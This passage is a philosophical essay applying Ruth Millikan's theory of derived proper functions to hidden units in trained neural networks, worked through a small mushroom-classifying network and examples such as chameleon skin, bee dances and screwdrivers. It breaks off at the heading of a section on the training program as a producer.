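# Derived proper functions in trained neural networks

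## What are we asking when we ask what a hidden unit is for?

A derived proper function is a purpose that a thing has because of what produced it. The term comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a thing's proper function, or what it is for, depends on its history and not on what it can currently do. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which is partly why hearts exist today. But some things seem to have a purpose without any ancestors of their kind. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) uses the example of a chameleon whose skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has displayed before. On Millikan's view, the pattern is still for hiding the animal, because that is the job of the mechanism that made it.

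Artificial neural networks are full of parts that nobody planned. Engineers decide what a whole network should do, and an automatic training procedure adjusts its insides until the network more or less does it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Asking what such a mechanism does is different from asking whether it is *for* anything, in the way that a heart is for pumping blood, but people who study networks often confuse the two questions.

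### A network small enough to check by hand

The simplest networks pass numbers through a series of layers. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and the ones in between are hidden. Each layer consists of units. A hidden unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and puts the sum through a fixed formula. The most common formula, max(0, z), gives the sum z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The formula's output is the unit's activation. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

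Imagine a forest in which a mushroom is poisonous if it is red or spotted, but harmless if it is both or neither. Let x1 be 1 for a red mushroom and 0 for any other, and let x2 be 1 for a spotted mushroom and 0 for a plain one. A network with two hidden units can then flag the poisonous ones:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

An output y of 1 means "poisonous" and an output of 0 means "harmless".

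| Mushroom | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither red nor spotted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spotted only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red and spotted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h1 counts the marks, and h2 is active only when both are present, which subtracts two from the output and brings it back to zero. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), works through the same arithmetic with digits instead of mushrooms. The chapter also shows why this task needs hidden units. A network without them has one fixed weight for spots, and that weight would have to raise the output for pale mushrooms and lower it for red ones. The best such a network can do is answer 0.5 every time.

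A network could come to have these weights through training, which reduces a number called the loss that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For the mushrooms, the loss can be the squared error averaged over the four kinds. Suppose every number in the network is already as above, except that the weight from h2 to the output is −1 instead of −2. The network gets three of the four answers right, but it outputs 1 for the red spotted mushroom instead of 0, so the loss is 1/4. Gradient descent computes how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope for this weight is 0.5. With a step size of 0.5 and everything else held fixed, the weight moves to −1.25 and the loss falls to about 0.14. Further steps can bring the weight as close to −2 as we like.

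That slope was easy to calculate because the weight feeds directly into the output. For weights further back, the slopes are calculated by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output using the chain rule. As *Deep Feedforward Networks* points out, the term refers only to this calculation, not to the whole learning process. On the red spotted mushroom, the output is too high. Because h2 reaches the output through a negative weight, raising its activation would lower the output, so the weights coming into h2 should go up. If h2's outgoing weight were positive, its activation would need to go down instead. This correction is the closest thing to an instruction in h2's training, and it depends entirely on the error at the output and the weights that happen to lie in between.

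The designer of the network asked only for correct flags, not for h2 or any other unit that is active when both marks are present. Such units are called "hidden" because the training examples contain the right output for each input but nothing about what the layers in between should do. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method famous, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) write that the learning procedure "must decide" when the hidden units should be active, and that this amounts to deciding what the units should represent. "Decide" is a figure of speech, since the procedure is a few lines of calculus, but their results help explain the choice of word. They trained one network to detect whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical about its middle, and it arrived at a solution that a good engineer might have chosen. After 1,425 passes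 through the 64 possible rows, it did the task with two hidden units whose weights on either side of the middle were equal in size and opposite in sign, so that a symmetrical row cancelled to nothing. Within each half the weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, which guarantees that no unsymmetrical row can cancel.

The weights of the textbook's mushroom network were set by hand. If a person put h2 there to cancel the double count, then h2 has its purpose by design, as a screw does. We will therefore suppose that training produced these weights instead. The chapter notes that gradient descent could converge on exactly this solution, though it would usually find a messier one, and that the result depends on the starting weights.

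Suppose also that the hidden layer has a third unit, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 3), with an outgoing weight of −2, like h2's. The sum x1 + x2 is never more than 2, so h3 is zero for every mushroom in the forest, and its outgoing weight could be anything. Training on these four cases cannot change h3 either, because examples on which a unit of this type has zero activation do not change its weights. If h3 started out like this, it still has its initial weights. It is in the same layer as h2, in a network with the same overall purpose, but it has never affected an answer.

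### What a part does and what it is for

The obvious way to study h2 is to remove it. The output for a red spotted mushroom then rises from 0 to 2, so h2 evidently matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes causal relevance, whether changing a component affects the behaviour of interest, from causal role, what the component does, and warns that the same effect may fit several accounts of the role. Neuroscientists have met this problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain song region stops the singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing apparently stops the song by disrupting other circuits downstream. Similarly, later components in a language model can partly compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. The mushroom network avoids this problem because we can read h2's role from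 the formulas. h2 is active when both marks are present, and it lowers the output by two.

This is a causal-role function, which is what a part now contributes to some capacity of a larger system, whatever its history. The notion goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, usually mean this kind of function. When Sharkey and colleagues discuss a component's "functional role", they mean what activates it and what effects it has later in the network.

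Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that the causal-role notion of function is illuminating but does not capture purpose. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, where rain fills the rivers and keeps the soil moist, but they are not *for* anything. A can opener so badly made that it cannot open a can does not function as a can opener, but it is still for opening cans, which is why we call it a defective can opener. If Millikan is right about these cases, a thing can have a causal role without a purpose or a purpose without a causal role, so neither kind of function is a special case of the other.

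Millikan argues that purposes can go unfulfilled, so a theory based on an item's present powers has no good way to say what a broken item is failing to do. Resemblance to working items doesn't settle this, since driftwood may look like an oar without being for rowing, and a can opener designed on a new principle may resemble no other tool and still be for opening cans, even if it fails to open them. She appeals instead to history. Roughly, a thing has a proper function either because it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, and exists partly because they had it, or because its producer had a function and was supposed to perform it by making things like this one.

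Millikan's distinction can also be applied to the idle unit, h3, though she does not discuss this case herself. Suppose a memory fault changes the bias of h2 from −1 to −3, so that h2 now computes exactly what h3 computes. Both units give zero for every mushroom and have an outgoing weight of −2, and an engineer who measured all their present properties would find no difference except their position. By the causal-role standard they are equal, since neither contributes anything. Yet we may want to say that h2 is broken and h3 is merely idle. That would be true only if h2 had been for something before the fault, and only the history of the two units could make that so.

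Cummins would resist the temptation. As Ryder and colleagues recount, he argued that only artifacts have purposes in the full sense, because he could not see how an object could be *supposed* to do something unless somebody made it to do that. On his view, parts of an organism have only causal roles, and our interests as investigators determine which of these we single out. Hidden units are hard to place on either side of this line. The network is an artifact, and its makers had a purpose for it, but they had no purpose in mind for h2 and may never learn that it exists.

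### The unit, its activation and the feature

When people ask what "a neuron" in a network is for, they tend to switch between several things, which need not all have functions, or the same ones. One is the unit itself, with its incoming and outgoing weights. It lasts as long as the network does, has a training history, and can be damaged. Another is the unit's activation on one input. When h2 takes the value 1 for a particular red spotted mushroom, that value is a temporary state, which the unit produces for that mushroom and which lasts only until the network processes the next one. A unit that is working properly can still have an activation that contributes to a wrong output, because the input was bad.

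There are also features, which are patterns of activation, often over many units, that correlate with some property of the input. In the mushroom network, h1 is at 1 and h2 is at 0 when, and only when, exactly one mark is present. No single hidden unit peaks in those cases, since h1 rises to 2 when both marks are present. A second network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained shows the same thing on a larger scale. It learned facts about two family trees, such as who is whose aunt, and had to encode each of 24 people as a pattern over a group of six hidden units. One unit mostly tracked whether the person was English or Italian, another the generation, and another the branch of the family. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the other four right.

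This is the usual situation in large networks. Sharkey and colleagues report that single units often respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, and many researchers now look for features as directions that cut across units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add that "feature" is ambiguous. Researchers use it both for a pattern inside the model and for the property of the input that the pattern goes with, such as being a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. (Here it always means the pattern inside the model.) They also describe a difficulty that looks worse for purposes than for causal roles. One popular method for extracting features yields more or fewer of them, and finer or coarser ones, depending on settings the experimenter picks. Williams and colleagues accept this, since different decompositions may serve different explanatory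 aims. But a proper function depends on what happened in the past, which no setting chosen afterwards can alter. If features have proper functions, some ways of dividing up the network must fit its history better than others.

It therefore matters which of these a claim is about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), for example, proposes that a weight configuration in a language model gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss during training, much as biological traits get their functions from natural selection. Even if this claim about weights is correct, it takes a further step to show that a particular activation has a function when the network processes a particular mushroom.

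Philosophers care about that further step because it might help explain meaning. Suppose the camera takes flecks of mud on a plain red mushroom for spots. Then x2 is 1, h2 is 1, the output is 0, and the network classifies a poisonous mushroom as harmless. We would like to call h2's activation false, but if a state means whatever causes it, the activation means something like "red, and either spotted or muddy", which was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a woman who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. On this simple causal theory, her belief is about cats-or-small-foxes, so it is true, and so is every other apparent mistake. Teleosemantic theories bring in functions to prevent this. A thing can fail to perform its function, so if what a state means depends on its function, or on the functions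 of the mechanisms that make and use it, the state can occur when things are not as it represents them, and be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning, arguing that covariance between a state and some property is not enough, and that what matters is how the state supports a proper function under the conditions in which that function was selected. Having a function is not enough for meaning either, since hearts have a function but are not about anything.

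## What is a derived proper function?

Millikan set out her theory of functions in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where the definitions take up two chapters. Millikan gave a much shorter version five years later, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. Its two clauses cover the two ways of getting a function, by copying and through a producer, and an item needs to meet only one of them. Spelled out a little further, an item has a certain effect as a proper function if:

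- it is a reproduction of earlier items that had this effect, partly thanks to the features it copies from them, and it exists because they had it; or
- an earlier device produced it, and that device had the effect as a proper function in its circumstances and normally brings the effect about, in such circumstances, by producing something like this item.

The clause about producers yields derived proper functions. It mentions proper functions itself, so anyone who applies it has to ask where the producer's function came from. That function may derive from the producer's own producer, but the chain has to end with something that has its function through copying.

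Millikan intends her definition to state what functions are, as "water is H2O" states what water is, although people recognised water long before there was any chemistry. She is not analysing what people have in mind when they talk of functions. This is her answer to critics of historical theories, who point out that William Harvey discovered what the heart does for the body without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan (2002) explains in *Biofunctions* that "proper" comes from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", so it is not a term of praise.

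### Copies and direct functions

In Millikan's sense, one thing reproduces another when it is like the other in some respect and would have differed in that respect if the other had. A photocopy reproduces the words on a page, but one raindrop does not reproduce another just by having the same shape. Things that resemble one another because of repeated copying from the same models form what the 1984 book calls a reproductively established family.

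Hearts are less simple than photocopies, because a child's heart is not copied from a parent's. If a surgeon alters a mother's heart, the children she has later do not inherit the alteration. Parents pass on copies of their genes, and one function of those genes is to build hearts. The book therefore also allows higher-order families, such as hearts, whose members are alike because they were made by things whose function is to make them.

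An item in such a family has a direct proper function if earlier members had some effect and the family lasted partly because they had it. This condition alone would give functions to the stages of any cycle, since each stage helps to bring about the next round. Clouds, for example, would have the function of making rain, because rain fills the rivers from which new clouds form. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan also requires that the trait had competitors. Items with the trait must have tended to produce the effect where rivals without it did not, and this difference must explain why the trait survived.

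In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, Millikan complains that readers wrongly took her to hold that all proper functions come from the selection of genes. Her *Naturalizing Intentionality* lists many other things that people or animals reproduce because of their effects, including customs, words and behaviours learned by trial and error. The English imperative, for instance, survives because hearers gain often enough by doing what speakers tell them to do, though they need not comply most of the time. We therefore can't infer what usually happens from a proper function. A child who teases for sweets will keep it up even if the parents seldom give in, and predators eat most small animals whose colouring has the function of hiding them.

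A kind of thing can also lose a function. Capraru's example, in *Teleological functional explanations* (2024), is the ostrich's wing, which is no longer for flying, though it exists partly because remote ancestors flew with theirs. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan finds it sensible to count as functions only effects that selection favoured and that the trait still sometimes has, though she does not insist on this. A human baby that falls into very cold water stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. This hardly ever happens now, and she would say that the reflex has a function it seldom performs. Functions are lost by kinds, so a single deaf ear keeps its function while other ears still hear.

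An item normally has a series of direct functions, each of which it performs by way of the one before, and this will matter for derived functions. By pumping blood, the heart supplies the organs with oxygen, and by doing that it keeps them working. Millikan denies that any one of these is *the* function of the heart.

How earlier items performed the function also matters. A Normal explanation, which Millikan writes with a capital N, describes how items of a kind performed their function in the past cases that account for the present items. Kingsbury (2006), in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, illustrates this with the heart. The most basic Normal explanation of pumping includes the heart's structure, the circuit of vessels around it and the electrical impulses that stimulate it. A more detailed one might add where the impulses come from. The conditions in the basic explanation are the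 Normal conditions for pumping. Normal conditions need not be common. For example, most wild seeds fall on infertile ground, but the seeds that account for today's plants fell on fertile ground, so fertile ground is a Normal condition for a seed.

### Functions to produce a match

A heart does much the same thing at every beat. Millikan points out that an adding machine also does one thing every time, which is to produce the sum of the numbers fed into it, even though that sum may be 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next. Her rule is to describe a function in the most general terms that still explain how the item performs it.

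She supports the rule with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Fruit flies that live under great heat for many generations develop thicker skins. A thick skin would protect them from cold in the same way, by slowing the exchange of heat, so it is better to say that the skin is for insulation than that it is for keeping heat out. The rule does not justify every general description, however. Millikan remarks in a footnote that an adding machine might instead look up each answer in a huge chart of sums. Then no general principle would be at work in getting the sums right, and "it adds the inputs" would not correctly explain how the machine gets them, though it could for another machine that gives identical answers.

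A relational proper function is a function to produce something that stands in a given relation to something else. Millikan's standard example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than to make it any particular colour, and by doing that to keep predators from seeing the animal. The mechanism makes only the skin colour and not the background, but Millikan sees nothing suspicious in this, since a carver can make a wooden spoon without making the wood.

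When the chameleon is on brown bark, the bark is the adaptor, the particular thing to which the mechanism must fit its product on this occasion. Given the bark, the mechanism has the adapted proper function of turning the skin brown. ("Adapted" here does not refer to evolutionary adaptation.) An adapted proper function is conditional on the adaptor, so the mechanism loses this one as soon as the chameleon climbs onto a green leaf.

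The adapted device is the resulting brown of this animal's skin, produced by this mechanism in these circumstances, and not brown in general. If the shade is new to chameleons, the colour has no direct function when described only as this shade of brown. But the mechanism that produced it had the further function of hiding the animal by matching its skin to its surroundings, so the brown skin has the derived function of hiding the animal.

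The dance of the honeybee is more complicated, because the product has to guide another animal. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other workers watch and fly to the nectar. In the best-known version of the code, the angle between the straight part of the dance and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the nectar and the sun. If the sun is due south and the nectar lies to the south-east, the bee dances at 45 degrees to the left of vertical. The mechanism in the bee that produces dances has the relational function of making a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, so that other workers fly there and bring back nectar.

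| | Chameleon on brown bark | Bee with nectar to the south-east |
|---|---|---|
| Relational function of the mechanism | make the skin match the background | make a dance that corresponds to the nectar's position |
| Adaptor | the brown bark | the position of the nectar |
| Adapted function of the mechanism | turn the skin brown | make a dance at 45 degrees left of vertical |
| Adapted device | this brown skin | this dance |
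| Derived function of the device | hide the chameleon | send the workers south-east, and so bring in nectar |

Perhaps no bee in this lineage ever danced at this angle before, because there was never nectar in that direction. Millikan raises the worry that selection cannot have favoured a dance that never occurred, so it is hard to see how this dance could be for anything. She replies that the worry comes from describing the dance too narrowly. Bee dances differ in their angles, but whenever they work, they send workers off in a direction that depends, by the same rule, on the angle of the dance. Selection favoured bee dances because they did this. Under this general description, the dance has many ancestors and an old function. When the angle is 45 degrees to the left, performing that function means sending the workers south-east.

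### What a producer can pass on

A mechanism usually has several functions, and its products do not inherit all of them. Millikan's book puts the limit in a phrase, that the product receives those functions of its producer that "lie beyond" making the product. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Synthese*, turns this into an exact definition. Call the producer m and the product m\*. Then m\* has an effect F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

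1. m has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. m performs F2 by first performing F1, so that F2 is the more distant of the two;
3. m produced m\* in a way that at least roughly fits a Normal explanation of how m performs F1.

F1 is the function of making the product. For the chameleon, m is the pigment mechanism, m\* is the brown skin, F1 is turning the skin brown, and F2 is hiding the animal.

The requirement that F2 come after F1 excludes many pairs of functions. Roloff contrasts functions in series with functions that an item performs independently, perhaps on different occasions. A duck's feathers keep it warm and also trap air that keeps it afloat, but they do not do one by doing the other. Other functions run side by side, as when blood carries oxygen, nutrients and hormones at once. In neither case does one function come after the other. Roloff also mentions that real chameleons may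 change colour to signal to one another as well as, or instead of, hiding. Suppose a single mechanism does both, turning the skin brown on bark and bright orange in front of a rival. Threatening rivals is then a function of the mechanism, but the mechanism does not perform it by turning the skin brown, so threatening rivals is not a function of the brown skin.

Turning the skin brown is also not a derived function of the brown skin, because that job is over once the skin exists. A derived function is something the producer still has to do and does through the product, so the definition includes only what comes later in the series. The functions a product inherits need not depend on the adaptor, though. For the bee dance, "send the workers south-east" depends on where the nectar is today, while "bring in nectar" is the same for every dance. Roloff counts both as derived functions of the dance.

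The producer in the definition can be anything with a proper function, so it may itself be the product of something else. On Millikan's account, learning works this way. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. The mechanism behind this has the relational function of putting the pup into a state that makes it eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the mechanism has the adapted function of producing a state that leads to eating sea urchins, and that state has the derived function of getting the pup to collect and eat them. If she eats abalone, the same kind of mechanism produces a state with a different function. Some of these products have relational functions of their own. For example, a mechanism for forming concepts produces concepts, which then help form beliefs. Millikan allows such nesting to any depth.

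In this way, something can have a very recent function because of a mechanism that evolved long ago. Roloff's example is a person who hears about democracy for the first time. If people have an evolved mechanism whose function is to form concepts of whatever they have just encountered, then on this occasion it has the adapted function of forming a concept of democracy. The resulting concept has the function of collecting and storing information about democracies. Our distant ancestors had no dealings with democracies that could explain why we have the concept, and Roloff's account doesn't require any.

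### Products that come out wrong

Suppose the chameleon is on brown bark and its skin turns bright green. The green skin cannot hide the animal, but on Millikan's view hiding it is still what the skin is for. The mechanism's function is to hide the chameleon by making a skin colour, and it made this one in roughly the way it makes colours that match. In her book, a product has its derived functions as long as its production "approximates (in some undefined degree)" to a Normal explanation. Millikan explains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that producers sometimes work under conditions that are not normal for them, so their products may lack the structure they need to do their job.

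She calls this a fact of considerable importance, and beliefs show why. On her theory, beliefs are adapted devices, and the mechanisms that form them have the function of producing true ones. Roloff points out that if every belief came about in a completely Normal way, every belief would be true. A definition that accepted only perfectly made products would therefore imply that a person with a false belief had no belief at all.

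A mechanism can produce the wrong result without being broken. Roloff compares this to a coffee machine that has no coffee in it. Similarly, a chameleon in strange light might turn the wrong colour even though its pigment mechanism is working perfectly. A good result can also be misleading, because it may be due to luck. Kingsbury imagines finding a bright green chameleon on a brown log and moving it to some grass. Its skin now hides it from predators, but only by luck. In the Normal explanation, the skin matches because the mechanism made it match the place where the animal already was.

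A bee's mistake has an odder result, at least if we follow the definitions strictly. Suppose the nectar is to the south-east but the bee dances at an angle that stands for south-west. The bee's mechanism was supposed to send the workers south-east by producing a dance, so the dance seems to have the derived function of sending them south-east. But the dance also belongs to the family of bee dances, which all have the function of sending workers in the direction that corresponds to their angle, in this case south-west. The dance would then have two functions and be unable to perform both. Roloff mentions that Millikan's theory can account for conflicts between functions, but does not discuss this case. I don't think the result is absurd, since the other bees will follow the dance even though it isn't doing what the bee's mechanism is for. But it shows that "the function of the product" can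 be ambiguous when something has gone wrong.

Roloff considers how far an item's production can depart from a Normal explanation before the item no longer has a derived function. The example comes from the philosophers Justin Garson and David Papineau, who think that learned structures in the brain can get functions of their own from selection within the brain. When an action leads to something rewarding, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the action. Nicotine and alcohol cause this release directly, whether or not anything rewarding has happened. Garson and Papineau conclude that the connections strengthened by the drug have no derived function, because the normal learning system did not produce them. Roloff replies that the strengthening happens as it always has and only the source of the dopamine is unusual. Roloff thinks this is close enough to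 a Normal explanation for the connections to have derived functions.

Roloff's reading fits the wording, but no one can measure an "undefined degree", and a stricter reader could draw the line elsewhere. Millikan acknowledges that her definition has borderline cases, all of which concern either derived functions or members of higher-order families, where a partial failure of the producer makes it unclear whether the item has the function. The chameleon that turns green by mistake is not a borderline case, but a mechanism that malfunctioned and secreted a drop of clear fluid instead of pigment might be.

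### How a screwdriver gets its function

Tools can have functions through either clause of the definition. A screwdriver factory copies earlier screwdrivers, which people kept copying because they were good for turning screws. A new screwdriver therefore has the direct function of turning screws, in the same way that a heart has the function of pumping blood.

The person who made the first screwdriver had nothing to copy, but Millikan holds that any artifact that someone makes for a purpose has that purpose as one of its proper functions. On her theory, this is because the maker's purpose itself has a function. As Kingsbury explains, a desire has the function of helping to bring about its own fulfilment, and it gets this function from the evolved mechanisms that produce desires. If an inventor wants to be able to turn screws and makes a tool to do so, the desire is supposed to be fulfilled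 by means of the tool. The tool then satisfies the clause about producers, so it is for turning screws even if it snaps at the first attempt. This is why Millikan says that she needs evolutionary theory to show that even a screwdriver has a proper function.

For most tools, the maker's purpose and the history of copying give the tool the same function. They can differ, and Millikan thinks they often do for words. An English sentence has the function that explains why speakers keep using sentences of that form, which for an ordinary statement is to give hearers true beliefs. It also has whatever purpose the speaker has on that occasion. When someone lies, the sentence has both functions, even though they conflict. Similarly, a workshop might copy an ordinary screwdriver solely to sell it for prising the lids off paint tins. The tool would be for turning screws, because it is a copy of a screwdriver,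 and also for opening tins, because the workshop made it to do that.

On Roloff's definition, a customer who buys an ordinary screwdriver and opens tins with it does not give the screwdriver a new function, at least not directly, because the customer did not produce it. The customer produces the action of prising with the screwdriver, and that action is for opening the tin. To give the screwdriver itself a new derived function, the customer would have to make or at least remake it, for instance by filing down the end.

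Some tools, such as the cameras and blood pressure gauges Roloff mentions, have relational functions and make products of their own. A gauge's function is to give a reading that corresponds to the pressure in a patient's arm, whatever that pressure is, so that a doctor can act on it. If the pressure is 120, the gauge's adapted function is to give a reading of 120. The reading is an adapted device, and its derived function is to inform the doctor's treatment, even though the gauge's designer never had this patient or this reading in mind.

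### Do the two clauses describe one thing?

Some philosophers suspect that Millikan uses "proper function" for two different properties. A heart's function depends on a long history of selection among hearts, while the function of a new skin pattern depends on what a mechanism did a moment ago. Beth Preston argued in 1998 that the kind of selection behind derived functions need not have "any of the characteristic features" of the kind behind direct ones, and Capraru quotes the passage with approval.

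Capraru adds that if derived functions followed from direct ones, it would be a contradiction to accept everything about the producer and deny that the product has a function. Suppose we grant that certain structures in the chameleon's brain have the function of hiding it, and that they have normally done so by producing patterns that match the background. It would be strange to deny that the pattern on its skin right now has a function, and Capraru agrees that it has one, but there is no apparent contradiction in denying it. Capraru concludes that Millikan needs a separate clause to give the pattern its function, and that strictly speaking there is no such thing as a proper function, only direct functions and derived functions.

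This complaint is more serious because Millikan argues, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, that a single phenomenon lies behind the functions of organs, tools, words and actions. She acknowledges that "has a function" could have turned out to cover more than one phenomenon, just as "jade" turned out to name two different minerals.

Millikan replied to Preston in 1999, and again in a reworked version for *Biofunctions*, that adapted and derived functions are relational functions described less generally, not additional functions. This is clearly right about adapted functions. If the mechanism's function is to match the skin to the background, and the background is brown, it would be a contradiction to deny that its function in these circumstances is to turn the skin brown. Attributing this adapted function to the mechanism involves only its relational function and an adaptor, which here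 is the brown background.

Derived functions need one more step, from the producer to the product, and Capraru questions this step. Millikan makes it by describing the product relationally as well. Chameleons have had skins that matched their backgrounds for a very long time. Those skins hid the animals, which therefore left descendants whose skins matched *their* backgrounds. Described this way, today's brown skin belongs to a family that lasted because its earlier members hid chameleons, as the clause about copying requires. So if Capraru's premises include the history that gave the mechanism its function, it does seem contradictory to accept them and deny that the matching pattern has a function. The denial looked consistent only because "the present pattern" picks out the skin by its new colour rather than by its match to the background, which chameleon skins have long had.

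Capraru anticipates something like this reply and offers the pen as a counterexample. A chameleon's coloring forms right against the background it has to match, whereas a pen made in a factory may be used many years later by somebody unknown on another continent. The pen does not match anything when it leaves the factory, so the factory cannot be reproducing a relation between a device and its surroundings.

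Roloff answers that not every function has to be relational. Pens and hammers, like hearts, are supposed to produce the same effect every time, while cameras and chameleon skins have to fit something. A theory is no worse for describing both kinds correctly. This answer works for ordinary pens, which are copies of earlier pens and have non-relational direct functions, but not for the first pen ever made. For that case Millikan has to rely on the maker's purpose. Capraru looks for a match between the pen and the place where somebody will use it, which seems to me the wrong match to require. On Millikan's account the relevant adaptor would be the designer's intention, which a new pen can fit from the start. Human beings have long had a capacity to make things that serve their intentions, and that capacity has lasted because the things often did serve them.

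On this reply, the family that includes the first pen is very broad. Brown skins on brown bark have a lot in common with green skins on green leaves, but the first pen, the first screwdriver and the first wheel have little in common except that somebody meant to use each to get something done. A sceptic could say that "things made to serve an intention" merely restates the clause about producers. I think the reply succeeds completely for the chameleon and the bee, but succeeds for inventions only if we accept a family that loose. Roloff offers a more modest kind of unity, that every proper function depends on some history of selection, whether of the item itself or of something that produced it. This holds for all of Millikan's cases. Garson finds derived functions inelegant but agrees that they can serve the purpose she gives them.

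If derived functions are redescriptions, they cannot contain anything that was not already in the producer. Roloff concludes that a mechanism with no relational function has no adapted functions either, and that the products of a mechanism with no function at all have no derived functions. For example, a perfect double of a chameleon that formed by accident might turn brown on brown bark, and a hawk might miss it, but its brown skin would have no function.

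## Does the purpose of the whole network reach units nobody designed?

The clause about copying gives the original h2 no function, because h2 is not a copy of anything when training has just finished. Its weights began as random numbers, and training changed them step by step without copying any earlier unit. Whether training selects among weights, and gives units functions in that way, is a separate question.

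Copying a finished network can give some of the copied units direct proper functions. Suppose a park puts the network on a hundred rangers' phones because it flagged mushrooms correctly in tests where rival networks, which had no unit like h2, often failed. The h2 on each phone reproduces a unit that helped produce the correct flags, and it is there partly because the original did so. This meets Millikan's definition. Each phone also has a copy of h3, but h3 made no difference in the tests, so its copies get no function in this way. It is therefore easier to show that the copies of h2 have a function than that the original does, which is slightly odd.

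The original can have a function only under the clause about producers. The plausible producers are the designer, who wanted correct flags, and the training program, which set the weights. Millikan's examples are organs, tools, words and behaviours, so applying her definition to hidden units extends it. She might not accept every result.

### The designer's purpose

On Millikan's account, the network gets its purpose from its maker, as the first screwdriver did. In Roloff's terms, the designer's desire has the function of bringing about correct flags (F2), and it is supposed to do so by first bringing about a network (F1). The network therefore has the derived function of flagging poisonous mushrooms. It would have this function even if training had gone so badly that it flagged none.

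The designer's stated aim is only to get the flags right, but a designer usually intends something about hidden units such as h2 too. Somebody has to choose how many hidden units there will be, and a designer who knows the task is impossible without them will include some so that training can find a use for them. An electrician who puts three sockets in a kitchen wall doesn't know what people will plug in, but each socket is still for supplying power to something. Similarly, each hidden unit is for helping to get the flags right, by whatever means training finds.

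This gives h2 a very general function. h3 has it too, just as an unused socket behind the fridge is still for supplying power. The designer cannot have put h2 there to respond to red spotted mushrooms in particular, because they did not know that any unit would.

The route from designer to network also rests on a disputed view of intentions. On Millikan's theory, an intention is purposeful because it has a proper function, as a heart does. In her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, she writes that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological and intentional purposes. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues that there are such lines. It accepts that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only for that reason. It distinguishes proximate explanations of how an organism works now from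 ultimate explanations of why it evolved to work that way. On this view, an agent's intention is purposeful in the proximate sense and the neural mechanism in the ultimate sense, so the intention's purpose does not reduce to the mechanism's, even for someone who accepts derived functions.

The dispute makes little difference to the network as a whole, which is for flagging poisonous mushrooms on either view. It could matter more for h2. If intentions are purposeful in their own right, it is natural to think that they can give an artifact only the purposes the agent has in mind, and no designer has h2's particular role in mind. Millikan denies that purposes have this limit. She argues that even a conscious intention gets its content from historical relations that nobody can discover by introspection, so on her view a purpose might extend further than its owner realises. Someone who accepts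 the objection has a stronger reason to think that the designer's purpose covers only the parts the designer thought about.

### What passes from a whole to its parts

The simplest case of a part with a purpose is a part on a blueprint. Millikan mentions the circuit diagram that comes with a washing machine, which shows how the designers meant the machine to work, not necessarily how it does work. If the designers included a pump to drain the tub, then draining the tub is the pump's purpose, even if the pump is blocked.

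Now suppose the motor is heavy enough to stop the machine from creeping across the floor when it spins, although nobody planned this. Its weight helps the machine wash clothes, which is what the machine is for. But the motor is heavy because it contains a lot of copper and steel, and we would not normally say that it is heavy in order to hold the machine still.

Millikan says the same about several parts of animals. Gaps between the bones of a baby's skull make birth easier, but reptiles and birds have these gaps too, and they only need to break out of an egg. The weight of a flying fish returns it to the water, and the colour of blood makes blushing possible. She proposes to call such traits exaptations, because they were already there for other reasons when something else in the organism came to rely on them. They help to perform proper functions that are not their own, so a part can contribute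 to the purpose of the whole without having that purpose itself. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory draws a similar distinction between whole and part, but for meanings, by separating the content of an embedding (a list of numbers that stands for a word in a network) from the contents of its features.

Yet in the same paper Millikan describes a case in which parts do get functions from what they contribute. Suppose natural selection has equipped an animal with a mechanism for adding, because the animal needs sums to find food efficiently. She holds that each part's contribution to the adding is then a proper function of that part. This is consistent with what she says about skulls. The parts of the adding mechanism are there because they helped with the adding, whereas the gaps in the skull would have been there anyway. Whether a part has a function depends on why it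 is there, or why it is the way it is. A part can have a function without anyone having designed it, as the heart does.

h2 looks more like a part of the adding mechanism than like the heavy motor. Its outgoing weight is −2 because the output for red spotted mushrooms was too high when the weight was −1. The designer did not bring this about, except by starting the program, so the specific role of h2 has to come from the program if it comes from any producer at all.

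### The training program as a producer

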